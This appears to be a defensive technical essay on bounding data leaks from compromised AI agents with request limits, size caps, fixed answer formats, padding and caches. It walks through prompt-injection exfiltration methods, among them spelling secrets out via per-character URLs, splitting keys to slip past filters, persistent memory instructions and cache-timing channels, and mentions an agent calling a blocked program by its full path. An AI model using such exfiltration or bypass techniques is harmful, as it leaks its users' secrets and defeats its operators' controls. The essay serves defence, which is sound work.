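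The ten-page limit restricted the leak to ten characters per message. Ten digits carry about 33 bits, enough for a postal code or most telephone numbers but not for a 16-digit card number. Leaking more would have required another message containing instructions, so the attacker would have had to trick the victim again. Schwartzman demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it worked. He reported it to OpenAI, which deemed it "non applicable".

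OpenAI's later changes concern which pages ChatGPT may open. By 2025 ChatGPT refused to add data to a web address. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes how Radware's researchers got past this rule with ready-made addresses, one for each letter or digit. They reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December, according to SecurityWeek.

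OpenAI explained in January 2026 that ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the same safeguard covers searches and page visits by its Deep Research agent.

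The number of pages the agent opens still matters under this rule. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that an attacker whose website already has 36 recorded pages can assign one to each letter and digit. Each page the agent opens then leaks one character, or about five bits.

The attack on Claude that Willison reported also sent data one letter at a time, opening a separate page for each letter. In September 2025 he had shown how a developer could limit the same tool to five uses. With that limit, the agent could have sent about four letters per task after opening the attacker's first page.

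An attacker who has to trick the user again for every few characters may give up. *Isolated but Exposed*, the study of a malicious tool that steals an agent's memory, describes an attack that avoids this repeated effort. Popular agent frameworks typically allow 5 to 20 tool calls per user question, and each call to the malicious tool can carry only a few stored records. The attack therefore stops before it reaches the limit and leaves an instruction in the agent's memory. When the user later asks about something else, the instruction can restart the theft with a new allowance of calls.

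The test agent ran on GPT-5-mini and had 200 medical records in its memory. In one version of the attack, the instruction lasted only as long as the conversation. The attack took 14% of the records if the user used the malicious tool once and 47% if the user used it in 20 separate conversations. In another version, the instruction went into long-term memory. A single use of the tool, followed by 200 everyday questions in new conversations, gave the attacker 76.5% of the records.

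Those 200 questions were on the same topic as the planted instruction, which made the agent more likely to retrieve it. When the questions were less similar to the instruction, the share fell to 42%. On two commercial platforms, the version that used long-term memory took 34% (Dify) and 29.5% (Coze). The limit on each question worked as intended, but there was no limit on the total across questions, so even the lowest of these figures is far more than the calls allowed for one question would have yielded.

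A firm can add that limit by keeping additional counters that do not reset when a task ends. If the gear agent runs 100 tasks a day with 20 queries each, it can send 2,000 queries, or 300,000 bytes, a day. A limit of 500 queries per user per day would reduce this to 75,000 bytes, and leaking the 10 MB database would take 134 days instead of 34. The limit covers all of a user's tasks, whether they began with a typed question, a timer or an incoming email. Covering email is important because an attacker can also start tasks that way.

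A limit on each user's total queries does not protect documents that many users share. Forty employees with 500 queries a day each can together send 20,000 a day. An attacker who has compromised all their agents can extract the whole database in four days. For shared data, the gateway also needs a limit on the total queries from all agents that can read the same store.

A daily total is a rate limit because it resets every day. At 500 queries a day, an agent could leak 27 MB over a year. Only a total that never resets would cap the leak permanently, but an agent in regular use would eventually exhaust it. So in practice, totals across tasks mainly determine how long a large theft takes.

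### Secrets sent in pieces

Splitting a secret across several requests is useful to an attacker when a filter would recognise the whole secret. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how splitting affects an attack. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and had a secret key in its context. A user asked it to summarise a web page in which the researchers had hidden instructions to send the key to their server.

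Lan and colleagues ran 16 versions of the attack 30 times each. The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In half of the versions, the agent was told to send the whole key in one request, and in the other half, to send it in four pieces over four requests. It contacted the server in 99% of runs when told to send the key whole and in 77% when told to split it. Lan and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions were harder for the model to follow and that each further step was another chance to fail. A larger model might split a key more reliably, though it might also be more likely to refuse.

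The attacker benefited because single requests looked more innocent. The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. This figure is hard to interpret because any fragment of the key counts under the paper's definition, so a first request with a quarter of the key should count as fully as one with all of it. The paper also gives a share of 15.8% for the first three requests together. That cannot be right under the same definition, because every run that leaks in the first request also leaks in the first three.

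The paper also doesn't report how often all four pieces arrived, although it defines a measure for this. Its worked example loses part of the secret, because four pieces of four characters hold only 16 of the key's 20 characters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small model will try to split a secret when a web page tells it to, but not that the attacker receives the whole secret.

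A request limit is more useful when an attacker has to split a secret across several queries, because each piece uses up one request. Suppose a filter catches any query containing more than four characters of a key. A 256-bit key written in 43 characters then takes 11 queries to send, so the usual limit of 20 does not stop it. A limit of 10 lets 40 characters through and holds back 16 bits, which leaves 65,536 possibilities that a computer can try almost at once. A limit of 5 holds back 136 bits, far too many to guess, so the attacker has to wait for another task.

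The filter limits the size of each leaked piece and the request limit caps the number of pieces, so each makes up for a weakness of the other. Lan and colleagues recommend both a limit per session and checks that compare requests with one another, but they tested neither. They did test other defences, but only against the attack that sends the key in one piece.

### Detection, and secrets that fit in one request

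A theft that has to continue for weeks gives the firm time to discover it, provided that someone checks the gateway's log, which contains the evidence. The user is unlikely to notice. In 95% of the successful attacks in *Silent Egress*, the agent's final answer showed no sign of the leak.

A request to an attacker's server would stand out less from a research agent, which visits unfamiliar websites all day, than from the agent Lan and colleagues tested. They consider outgoing traffic a very clear signal because their agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages, but an agent summarising a harmless page had no reason to contact it.

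Refused requests are a better signal, because a task that keeps hitting its limit is worth investigating. *Isolated but Exposed* provides some evidence for this. When the researchers tried three older extraction methods, the user never received a proper answer, so anyone would have noticed that something was wrong. The paper's own attack stopped short of the limit and let the agent answer properly in 80% of cases when the user called on the tool in 20 conversations. The limit therefore exposes careless attackers, and to avoid hitting it an attacker has to take less data at a time.

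A request limit doesn't help if the secret fits in one request. Schwartzman also tried a simpler version of his attack in which ChatGPT opened only one of six pages, and the choice of page disclosed the user's age group. In *The Framing Gap*, the agent could take only one step, which amounts to a request limit of one. Plainly worded instructions to send a secret token to an outside address never worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o. But when the researchers presented the token as a signature or a configuration value that the request had to include, GPT-4o sent it in all 20 trials of each version.

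## What do size caps on queries and answers prevent?

In the running example, 20 queries of 200 characters can carry 24,000 bits per task. Cutting either the size cap to 100 characters or the request limit to 10 queries would halve that.

A cap on answers is a different defence from a cap on queries. It directly limits leaks when the answering side holds the secret, such as when an outsider questions a model that can read private files. When the agent asking the questions holds the secret, a cap on answers mainly limits how much text written by strangers reaches the agent, including injected instructions.

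### Unneeded text in a query

The gear agent might ask, "Which firms in Germany sell helical gears with a 40 mm bore?" That takes 60 characters. It could also send the same question in 400 characters by adding a greeting, a description of the machine and the reason the firm needs the gears. The extra 340 characters are data padding. An honest agent might add them out of habit, but at 6 bits per character they could carry 2,040 bits, or almost eight 256-bit keys.

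A cap of 200 characters removes half of this message. The question takes up only 60 of those characters, and the other 140 could hold three keys. With a cap of 60, the agent could still send a key in place of the question, because a key is only 43 characters long. A cap of 42 would hold back just four bits of the key, leaving the attacker 16 possibilities to try. A cap therefore can't protect a key if it allows an ordinary question in free text.

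A query cap is more useful for slowing the loss of large files. Lowering the cap from 200 characters to 60 increases the number of tasks needed to leak the 10 MB database from 3,334 to 11,112.

The question about gears can also carry a message without any extra text. If an attacker has trained the agent to use a code, the bore size could stand for part of the secret. A choice among 64 plausible sizes carries 6 bits, and a length cap does not prevent this.

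The gateway has to measure the whole outgoing request, including the web address, the headers and any attachment. If it measured only the search terms, the agent could move any data over the cap into another field.

### Unneeded text in an answer

Suppose the agent asks when a trade fair opens. The answer is a date of about 13 characters, but the website returns two pages of text, about 6,000 characters, most of it probably advertising and travel directions. Capping the answer at 100 characters would remove more than 98% of the text in which someone could have hidden instructions.

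A shorter answer leaves an attacker less room to make an instruction seem plausible. In *The Framing Gap*, whether GPT-4o sent the token depended on how plausible the instruction was made to seem. But 100 characters is enough for a sentence telling the agent to open a particular page, or for a false date.

A size cap does not stop an attack that needs only a short answer, such as an account number. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe such an attack that needs no hidden instruction. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and keep its details. An attacker has put their own account number in the invoice, so when the user asks the agent to pay it on Tuesday, the money goes to the attacker.

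Capping the length of answers can also reduce how much data leaks out if the agent may open only web addresses it has already seen. The agent can then signal through its choice of which address to open, and a shorter answer can contain fewer addresses. If each address takes 40 characters, a 4,000-character answer can hold 100 of them, so one page visit can leak up to 6.6 bits. A 400-character answer can hold only ten, which lowers the maximum to 3.3 bits. The benefit shrinks during a task because addresses from earlier answers remain available.

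When an outsider questions a model that holds the secret, the leak is through the answer instead of the query, but the arithmetic is the same. A 500-character answer from a 64-symbol alphabet can carry 3,000 bits, however short the question was.

### When a message is too long

A gateway can refuse an oversized message or cut it short. It can also pass the message to a separate model to summarise, or accept only answers in a fixed format.

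Refusing an oversized query works well because nothing leaves, and an honest agent can send a shorter one. Refusing an oversized answer keeps its text from the agent, but the query has already gone out.

Truncation, or cutting a message off at the cap, works badly for queries. The first 200 characters of a question may not make sense on their own, so an uncompromised agent may get a poor answer. A compromised agent can still leak a secret by putting it at the start of the query.

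Truncating answers also keeps whatever comes first, which may not be what the agent needs. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by rhyannonjoy, describes an informal test in which a limit of 5,000 tokens cut a tutorial page off in the middle of a link, before the tutorial began. An attacker who controls a page can put instructions at the top, where truncation will not remove them.

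A separate model can read the whole page and return a short summary, which keeps the useful part wherever it appears on the page. But that model also reads any hostile text, and may follow an instruction in it or copy one into the summary. It should therefore have no tools and no access to secrets, and its summary should be capped too. Girrens and Wang treat a summary of untrusted text as no more trustworthy than the original.

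Anthropic's web tools have a similar feature called dynamic filtering. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude writes and runs code that selects the relevant search results before Claude reads them. This saves tokens and probably reduces an uncompromised agent's exposure to hostile text. It does not restrain a compromised agent, because the same model writes the filter and reads the filtered results.

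### Answers in a fixed format

A fixed format limits the number of possible answers, which is what the leakage bound depends on:

| Permitted answer | Number of possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 16 categories | 16 | 4 |
| A date within a given ten years | about 3,650 | 11.8 |
| 500 characters from 64 symbols | 64^500 | 3,000 |

An outsider who can get only yes-or-no answers needs at least 256 of them to extract a 256-bit key, whereas one free-text answer could contain the whole key. When an agent accepts only yes or no from strangers, they can't include instructions in their answers. They can still give a wrong answer, so the agent might believe that an uncertified supplier is certified.

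In SPA, Girrens and Wang's design for an agent that keeps information between requests, a separate model converts web pages into fields such as yes-or-no answers. This model receives the untrusted text and one task, and it has no tools. Its answer must follow a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an answer may contain and the type of value each may hold. The system rejects any answer that does not fit.

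The planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, never receives the converted answer. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a simple program then carries out the plan without adding or reordering steps. The plan can include branches and loops, but hostile text cannot add a new action to it.

Girrens and Wang also attach two labels to every piece of data, one for how confidential it is and one for how trusted it is. Data derived from several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them. Before the plan runs, a checker rejects it if a tool would receive data that is too confidential or not trusted enough for that tool. If the firm's budget is confidential and the search tool may receive only public data, the checker rejects two plans that a size cap would allow. The first puts the budget into a search. The second searches only if the budget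 exceeds some amount, so the search itself would reveal something about the budget.

The researchers tested SPA on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel and banking tasks, with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano model. In 949 runs with injected instructions, the attacker succeeded in 0.4% without the label checks and in none with them. But the checks also cut the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 53% to 29%, mostly because ordinary tasks often require acting on information from outside.

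This result doesn't show how much the schema contributed. Every version of SPA in the test used schemas and a fixed plan, and the attack rate was already close to zero without the label checks. The attacks also put instructions into tool results, which SPA's planner never reads, so they were a weak test of false values that fit the format.

A schema limits the size of an answer only if its fields are narrow. JSON schemas permit free-text fields of any length, and a schema with one of those does not limit the answer's size at all. Even with narrow fields, a sender could signal through the way the answer is written. In JSON, the order of the fields and the spacing between them do not affect the meaning, and 40 and 40.0 are the same number. The gateway can prevent this signalling by reading the values and writing them out again in one standard form.

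Fixed formats are at least as useful for queries. Instead of writing a question, the gear agent could fill in a form, choosing from 50 types of gear, 200 countries and 100 bore sizes. That gives a million possible queries, or about 20 bits each, compared with 360 bits for 60 characters of free text. Leaking the 256-bit key would then take 13 queries, and leaking the 10 MB database would take about 200,000 tasks. The agent could ask only what the form's designer had foreseen, which is acceptable for a supplier search but not for open-ended research.

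### Messages of equal length

Fixed-size messages protect against someone who can see the length of encrypted messages but not their contents. If queries can be 1 to 200 characters long, their length can carry up to 7.6 bits per query, or about 153 bits in a task of 20 queries. If the gateway pads every query to 200 characters, the watcher learns only the number of queries, which carries 4.4 bits, and whatever they can infer from the timing.

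Using filler to make every message the same length does not stop an attacker who owns the destination and reads the text. This defence needs a size cap because the gateway can only fill messages to a common length if there is a maximum length. The gateway must also supply the filler. If the agent supplied it, the filler would be data padding and could contain a secret.

Padding queries adds little traffic. Lengthening a 60-character question to 200 characters more than triples its size, but 20 such queries still total only 4,000 characters. Padding answers adds more because their lengths vary so much. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 10 kB and a large page of documentation about 100 kB, so sending every answer at the larger size would multiply the traffic for an average page by ten.

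A compromise that uses less bandwidth is to pad each answer to the next of a few fixed sizes, such as 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 kB. An answer of more than 10 kB then at most doubles in size, and a watcher can distinguish only five lengths, which carry 2.3 bits. However, the sender has to add the filler before the answer crosses the network. A firm can arrange this with a research model it runs itself, but not with the open web.

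### Size settings in commercial web tools

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit the size of what passes through their web tools, mainly to control cost. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of its documentation for opening web pages, and OpenAI's web search guide describe most of the settings below. Anthropic's search tool documentation covers the limit on search queries.

| Setting | What it limits | Weakness as a security limit |
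|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, address length | 250 characters per web address | Up to 1,500 bits if the agent can choose the characters |
| Anthropic, search query length | Rejects queries over a maximum length | Anthropic does not state the maximum |
| Anthropic, content limit | Text from a fetched page, at a length the developer sets | Approximate, and does not apply to PDFs |
| OpenAI, search context size | Amount of search material the model receives: low, medium or high | Corresponds to no exact number of tokens |
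| OpenAI, returned-token budget | Search content returned over a whole run | Developers can set it to unlimited |
| OpenAI, search context window | 128,000 tokens | Roughly 500,000 characters of ordinary text |

The limits on answers are far too high to keep out an injected instruction. Anthropic's sample configuration sets the content limit at 100,000 tokens, enough for the text of 40 average web pages by Anthropic's estimate of about 2,500 tokens each. PDFs are exempt from this limit, so whoever runs a website can avoid it by serving a page as a PDF, although Anthropic rejects PDFs that would exceed a separate limit on pages or file size.

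The 250-character limit on addresses restricts leaks less than the rule that Claude may open only addresses it has already seen. Willison (2025) considered this rule, which stops Claude from opening addresses it composes itself, the most protective of the tool's rules on which addresses it may open. He also noticed a gap: addresses in the output of a developer's own tools count as already seen. Anthropic now warns that this holds even when the tool repeats what Claude wrote. For example, a tool that runs Claude's code returns whatever the code prints, so Claude can print an address of its choice and then open it. The length limit then becomes the main restriction. Developers can close the gap by setting particular tools, or all of them, so that addresses in their output don't count as seen.

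Anthropic's fetch tool also rejects addresses that appear to contain a password or an access key, unless the developer or user supplied it. This filter has to recognise the secret, so it may miss one that the agent has disguised.

Developers can separately cap how many searches Claude makes in one turn, and failed searches count towards the cap. But a turn can span several requests to Anthropic's servers, and searches that Claude ran from code in earlier requests do not count. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent, web search is on by default and the cap is not available. A firm that relies on a fixed bound on leakage would therefore need to count searches itself, but a gateway on its network cannot count searches that run on Anthropic's servers.

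### Ways around a cap

Bytes are a safer unit for a gateway's size cap than characters or tokens. A 200-byte cap limits a query to 1,600 bits in any alphabet. A 200-character cap can allow up to 800 bytes, because UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses one to four bytes per character. The limit set by a token cap depends on the model's vocabulary, so it can change when the firm switches models. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits, and 50 tokens can carry up to 850 bits.

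A compressed answer can also get past a size cap, because a small file can expand into a very large one. A gateway that checks the size before decompression, or relies on the size stated in the file, may let far too much text through.

Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Zero Attack*, measured the second error with compressed archives. They gave coding agents an archive whose table of contents listed 3,896 bytes but which unpacked to 8.4 million bytes. Of 42 combinations of agent software and model, 32 unpacked more than 4 MiB (about 4.2 million bytes), a limit the agents hadn't been told about. None exceeded that limit when given a harmless archive with the same table of contents.

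The researchers then compared ways of enforcing the budget, without using a model. A gate that relied on the sizes declared inside the archive stayed within the budget in 30 of 50 tests and let through as much as 512 MiB in the others. A gate that counted the bytes as they came out and stopped before exceeding the budget stayed within it in all 50. This second gate took 58 milliseconds to unpack a harmless archive, compared with 6 for the ordinary program.

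These experiments concern files that agents unpack onto a disk. Qin and colleagues left confidentiality to future work and did not test caps on web answers. The lesson about counting should still apply to them, because a gateway can decompress an answer piece by piece, count the output and stop at the cap. For queries, the gateway only needs to count the bytes it sends. Compression lets an agent fit more of a document into 150 bytes, but those bytes still carry at most 1,200 bits.

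The same study also tested whether agents would use a safe tool when given the choice. When the researchers offered a size-limited unpacking tool alongside the usual ones, agents called it in 5 of 28 runs, and all 28 runs exceeded the budget. When they replaced the usual command with the limited tool, no run exceeded the budget. In a further test with a harder archive, one agent in 28 got around the replacement by calling the original program by its full path. None of these agents was trying to leak anything, so a size cap has to be compulsory even for honest agents.

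Paging returns a large result in several smaller parts. If the gateway caps each answer at 5,000 characters, an agent can still read a 100,000-character document in 20 parts. Glean's *Agent execution limits*, the documentation for a workplace agent product, recommends splitting large queries into smaller batches to work within such limits. To limit the total, the gateway needs to keep a running count across the task. Qin and colleagues note the same need in their design, where two extractions can each stay within the budget but together exceed it.

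A very tight cap on answers can also weaken the protection against leaks, because the agent needs more queries to page through a document. Reading the document in 20 parts uses up the gear agent's whole allowance of queries, so the firm may be tempted to raise the request limit to 40. That doubles the amount that can leak through queries, from 3,000 bytes per task to 6,000. Raising the limit need not weaken the protection if requests for further parts have a fixed form that leaves the agent little choice in what it sends.

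OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "unrestricted resource consumption" in its 2023 list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. It recommends limiting the size of what a caller sends and how often a caller may ask, and checking the setting that controls how many records one response returns. OWASP is mainly concerned with overload and cost, but the same measures would slow an outsider trying to copy a private store of data through its answers.

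Some products provide a way around their own cap. When a tool returns too much data, Glean shortens the answer but, where possible, adds a link to download the full result, and suggests using the link in a later analysis step. This suits Glean's aims of controlling cost, delay and output quality. But the cap fails as a defence against injected instructions if the agent can open the link, because the agent can then read the removed text in the download. The gateway would have to cap the download too, or remove the link.

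Glean's tools may also return the total number of matching records with the shortened answer. If the answering side holds private data, this total can reveal some of it. An outsider who asks for customers with a particular name and debt and gets a count of one learns that such a customer exists, even if the cap has removed the record.

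## What does answering repeated queries from a cache add?

An agent can stay within its request limit and size caps and still leak data by repeating a query, because someone watching the traffic can read a message in the number of repeats. A cache at the gateway prevents this. When the gear agent asks for German gear suppliers a second time, the gateway returns the answer it stored the first time. The search engine receives only one request, so nobody outside learns whether or when the agent asked again.

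### How the gateway handles a repeat

The gateway first normalises the query, for example by converting it to lower case and removing extra spaces, so that trivial differences disappear. It then looks for a stored answer to that exact text. If it finds one younger than the caching window, it returns that answer, and the query need not count towards the request limit because nothing has been sent out. Otherwise it sends the query out, stores the answer with the time, and passes the answer to the agent.

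The gateway should forward the normalised text, not the agent's original. Otherwise, the first copy of every query would still carry whatever the agent had encoded in its capitals and spaces. For free text, normalising matters more than caching. Without capitals, only 38 of the 64 base64 symbols remain, so a 200-character query holds about 1,050 bits instead of 1,200. Web addresses need more care, because some sites treat addresses that differ only in capitalisation as different pages.

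The gateway should cache only requests for information. *ToolCaching* (2026), a study of caching for the tools that language models call, points out that some calls send messages or make payments. If the gateway answered one of these calls from its cache, the message or payment would not be sent, but the agent would proceed as if it had been.

Web caches often check with a site whether a page has changed since they stored it. That check would show the site's owner that somebody had asked for the page again, so the gateway should not make it during the caching window. Skipping the check loses little, because *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) found that only 11.3% of servers replied to such a check by confirming that the page was unchanged.

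### How many bits a cache removes

Suppose a compromised agent can choose between two requests, A and B, and may send up to 20 in a task. Ignoring timing, it can produce about two million different sequences without a cache, enough to carry 21 bits. If a cache keeps answers for the whole task, each request leaves the system at most once. Only five sequences are then possible (nothing, A alone, B alone, A then B, or B then A), and they carry 2.3 bits.

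Caching adds almost no protection when the agent has more pages to choose from. With an approved list of 1,024 pages, the agent has 1,024 choices for its first request, 1,023 for its second, and 1,005 for its twentieth. The most it can leak over those twenty requests falls from 200 bits to 199.7, and leaking a 256-bit key takes two tasks with or without the cache.

| Requests the agent can choose from | Bits per task without a cache | Bits per task with a cache |
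|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 62.5 |
| 36 | 103.4 | 93.9 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 199.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 398.6 | 398.6 |

When the number of possible requests M is much larger than the request limit N, the cache removes roughly 0.72 × N(N − 1)/M bits. For the supplier form with a million possible queries (the last row), this is 0.0003 bits. With free text, the cache removes even less. A cache stops an agent from signalling by repeating queries but does very little against one that varies them.

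The row with 36 requests corresponds to the attack described earlier, in which the attacker has one recorded page for each letter and digit. Embrace The Red suggests caching pages, or blocking repeated visits to the same address within a session, as additional protection. With either measure, if an agent tried to spell out the postal code 10001, the attacker would see only the first 1 and the first 0. However, this reduces the channel's capacity by only about 9 of its 103 bits, and an attacker with more pages could assign several to each character. Caching is better than blocking for an honest agent, because the agent can still reread a page it has already opened.

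A cache still greatly reduces the leak when the agent can also encode data in the timing of its requests. If an observer can distinguish eight delays before each request, the agent with two possible requests can send about 80 bits without a cache and 7.2 with one. The cache hides the timing of repeats, but the observer can still see when each request is first made.

These figures assume that the window lasts at least as long as the task. With a one-hour window, an agent in an eight-hour task could send the same request eight times by waiting for the stored answer to expire. An agent with only one possible request could then send 3.2 bits instead of one.

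### Cached-only access

An ordinary cache sends a query out whenever it has no stored answer, so a compromised agent can get past it by asking something new. Under cached-only access, a query without a stored answer fails. An attacker who can see only requests that reach the outside web then always sees the same pattern, no requests, so the leakage bound for web queries is zero.

This holds only if failed queries don't affect what the cache's operator fetches later. If the operator added each missing page to the list for that night's crawl, the page's owner would see the request a few hours late. A cache filled by an independent crawler, like the one OpenAI uses to check links, avoids the problem.

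Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data, limits browsing to cached content, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's own network. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for enterprise, education and healthcare plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026), and in June began to extend it to personal accounts and small-business plans. A firm's queries still reach OpenAI, so the setting protects only against outsiders.

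The setting also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and it stops users from granting network access to code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor. ChatGPT may also not show images in ordinary replies, since loading an image from the web sends an outgoing request. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results may be limited, unavailable or stale.

OpenAI says Lockdown Mode is not guaranteed to prevent exfiltration, and several routes for leaking data stay open. The mode does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing in ChatGPT, or network access in Codex. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against actions that write data where an attacker might see the result. For example, if ChatGPT could post to a ticket system that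 outside contractors read, a compromised session could put a secret in a ticket without making any web request. Users with personal accounts can also switch the mode off for a single chat.

Instructions hidden in a web page still work when the page comes from a cache, because the crawler stores them with the rest of the text. They can lead the model to recommend the wrong supplier or to misuse an app that the administrator has left on. However, caching stops the attacker from tailoring each response to the agent's last query, as a live server could, because the stored page stays the same until the crawler's next visit.

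Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of the design because its restrictions are deterministic and don't depend on another AI system that an attacker might fool. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker. That seems right. OpenAI's advice that most users don't need the mode is a judgement about how likely they are to be attacked.

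Codex uses cached search by default for tasks on the user's own computer. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, it searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says it does this to reduce exposure to prompt injection, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Users can choose live search or turn search off. If the user gives Codex full access to the computer, the default changes to live search, which removes the cache's protection in the configuration where a compromised agent can read the most.

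Codex gained another mode, called "indexed", in June 2026. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Indexed Web Search* that the agent's search queries run live in this mode, but it can open only pages that OpenAI's server has approved. He rates the risk of prompt injection as low. Data can still leak, because the agent's free text once again leaves with every search. The text is harder for an attacker to collect because it goes to a search service and not straight to the attacker's website, but each search can carry as much data as any other free-text query.

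### A gateway that replays stored answers

Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe a research gateway that can run as an ordinary cache or in cached-only mode. They built an agent that writes mathematical proofs and tested it on 51 results from published papers. To keep the test fair, they let the agent search only for abstracts released before each result became public.

The gateway runs outside the agent's workspace and offers a single search tool. It ties a private token to each task, so nothing the agent writes in a query can change its task or the cutoff date. It stores each query's result in a cache used only for that run, and returns the stored result when the agent repeats the query. An audit log records the searches in a form that reveals later tampering. In replay-only mode, the gateway rejects any query that has no stored result and makes no new network requests.

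Miao and colleagues make no claim about leaks, but a defence against leaks needs most of these features. In the ordinary mode, a new query still goes out as free text, so the numbers above apply. Replay-only mode closes the channel. It suits tasks that somebody wants to run again with the same searches, such as an audit or a comparison of models, but in new research an honest agent would fail at its first query that isn't in the cache.

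The same experiments give a rough idea of what restricted access costs. Using the same agent and tasks, Miao and colleagues compared three levels of access:

| Access | Average proof score (out of 100) | Complete proofs (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| No web | 70.28 | 18 |
| Older abstracts only | 75.16 | 20 |
| Live web | 80.82 | 29 |

The agent with live web access may have done better partly because it found the published proof, which would be cheating in a test but is useful in ordinary work. The restricted agent also saw only abstracts, so a cache of whole pages might have closed some of the gap.

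### How long to keep an answer

A longer cache window reduces outside requests but makes answers staler. *ToolCaching* notes that an encyclopedia answer may stay valid for weeks and a share price for seconds, so a single window for all queries will be too long or too short for many of them.

Mansoor and colleagues measured how quickly web results age. They collected 8,072 questions, fetched the pages a search returned for each, and fetched them again after 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. They used the changes to estimate a half-life for each kind of question, the time after which the stored content has a 50% chance of being out of date. They assume that a finished answer ages 1.5 times as fast as the pages it is based on, so the chance that an answer of age t is stale is 1 − 2^(−1.5t/h), where h is the half-life.

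Mansoor and colleagues accept a 10% risk for stored answers. Under their formula, that gives a window of about a tenth of the half-life:

| Kind of question | Half-life | Window at 10% risk | Most times one query can go out in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days | 1 |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 1.6 days | 1 |
| Finance and news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 16 |
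| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 79 |
| Traffic and weather | 30 seconds (assumed) | never stored | no limit from the cache |

For the gear agent, which mostly looks up companies and products, a window of a day and a half would outlast almost any task. The last row shows a weakness, because if the gateway decides from a query's wording whether to store the answer, a compromised agent can word its queries as requests for live data and repeat them as often as the request limit allows.

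The windows in the table are probably shorter than they need to be, because the researchers counted every change to a page's main text. When they had a small language model check 396 changed pages, it classified only 34.3% of the changes as ones that would have made a stored answer wrong.

The researchers also compared ways of deciding whether to reuse a result a day after storing it. Setting a fixed reuse period for each kind of question avoided 99% of searches, but 23.1% of the reused results came from pages that had changed. Estimating the risk for each stored result avoided 98% of searches and cut that share to 3.3%. A trained model cut it to 0.1%, but reused far fewer results on questions from outside the researchers' collection.

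A firm should not expect savings this large from a research agent, because about three quarters of the test questions were rewordings of others, and the system also reused results for questions that were merely similar. The stale share does not count reused answers that never fitted the new question. In a separate check on 20 pairs of similar questions about different things, matching on similarity alone would have treated every pair as the same question. Adding a comparison of names caught only 15 of the pairs.

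Even when the cache avoids a search, the system may still send requests to websites. For about two thirds of the questions, the risk-based system reused only the list of search results and then fetched any page whose stored copy was missing or too old. The search engine received no query in those cases, but the owners of the fetched pages could see the requests. To hide a repeated query from everyone outside, the gateway has to store the pages as well as the search results, and serve both for the whole window.

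### Caches shared between tasks

A firm gets more from a cache if all its agents share it, since one employee's search can then answer another's. But a shared cache also lets one task pass information to another. Suppose the firm also runs a public customer assistant that uses the same gateway. A compromised gear agent that has a secret can encode it by opening some approved pages and not others. An outsider then has the assistant request all of these pages and measures how long each takes. Each page reveals one bit, because a stored answer comes back much faster than a new search. A stored answer takes about 5 milliseconds in the system that Mansoor and colleagues simulated, while *ToolCaching* puts an ordinary search at 700 to 2,000 milliseconds.

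This works even if every approved page belongs to a site the firm trusts, where an attacker could not otherwise see the requests. The channel is fairly narrow. An assistant limited to 20 requests can check only 20 pages, which conveys at most 20 bits per task. Checking a page that is not in the cache also stores a copy, so that page can't be used again until the window ends. However, 20 bits is still enough to leak the project budget.

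Caches can also reveal honest users' prompts. Companies that sell access to language models often use a prompt cache, which stores the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used response times to detect such caches and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared them across all users. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains that an attacker who tests one possible beginning after another can in principle reconstruct another user's prompt piece by piece.

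*CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that how well this works in practice depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware. A cache of search answers is an easier target because the difference in response time between a stored answer and a fresh one is so large. It is easier still when a compromised agent is trying to send the signal.

The remedy is to keep a separate cache for each task or each user, as Miao and colleagues do for each run. The gateway assigns each task or user an identity, stores answers under it, and searches only answers with the same identity. This also stops a hostile page that one agent has fetched from reaching everyone else's agents for the rest of the window. Delaying stored answers until they take as long as fresh ones would be a weaker remedy, since an out-of-date page can still reveal that it came from the cache.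 A cache that only an independent crawler fills doesn't need to be separated to prevent this leak, because agents' queries don't change what it holds.

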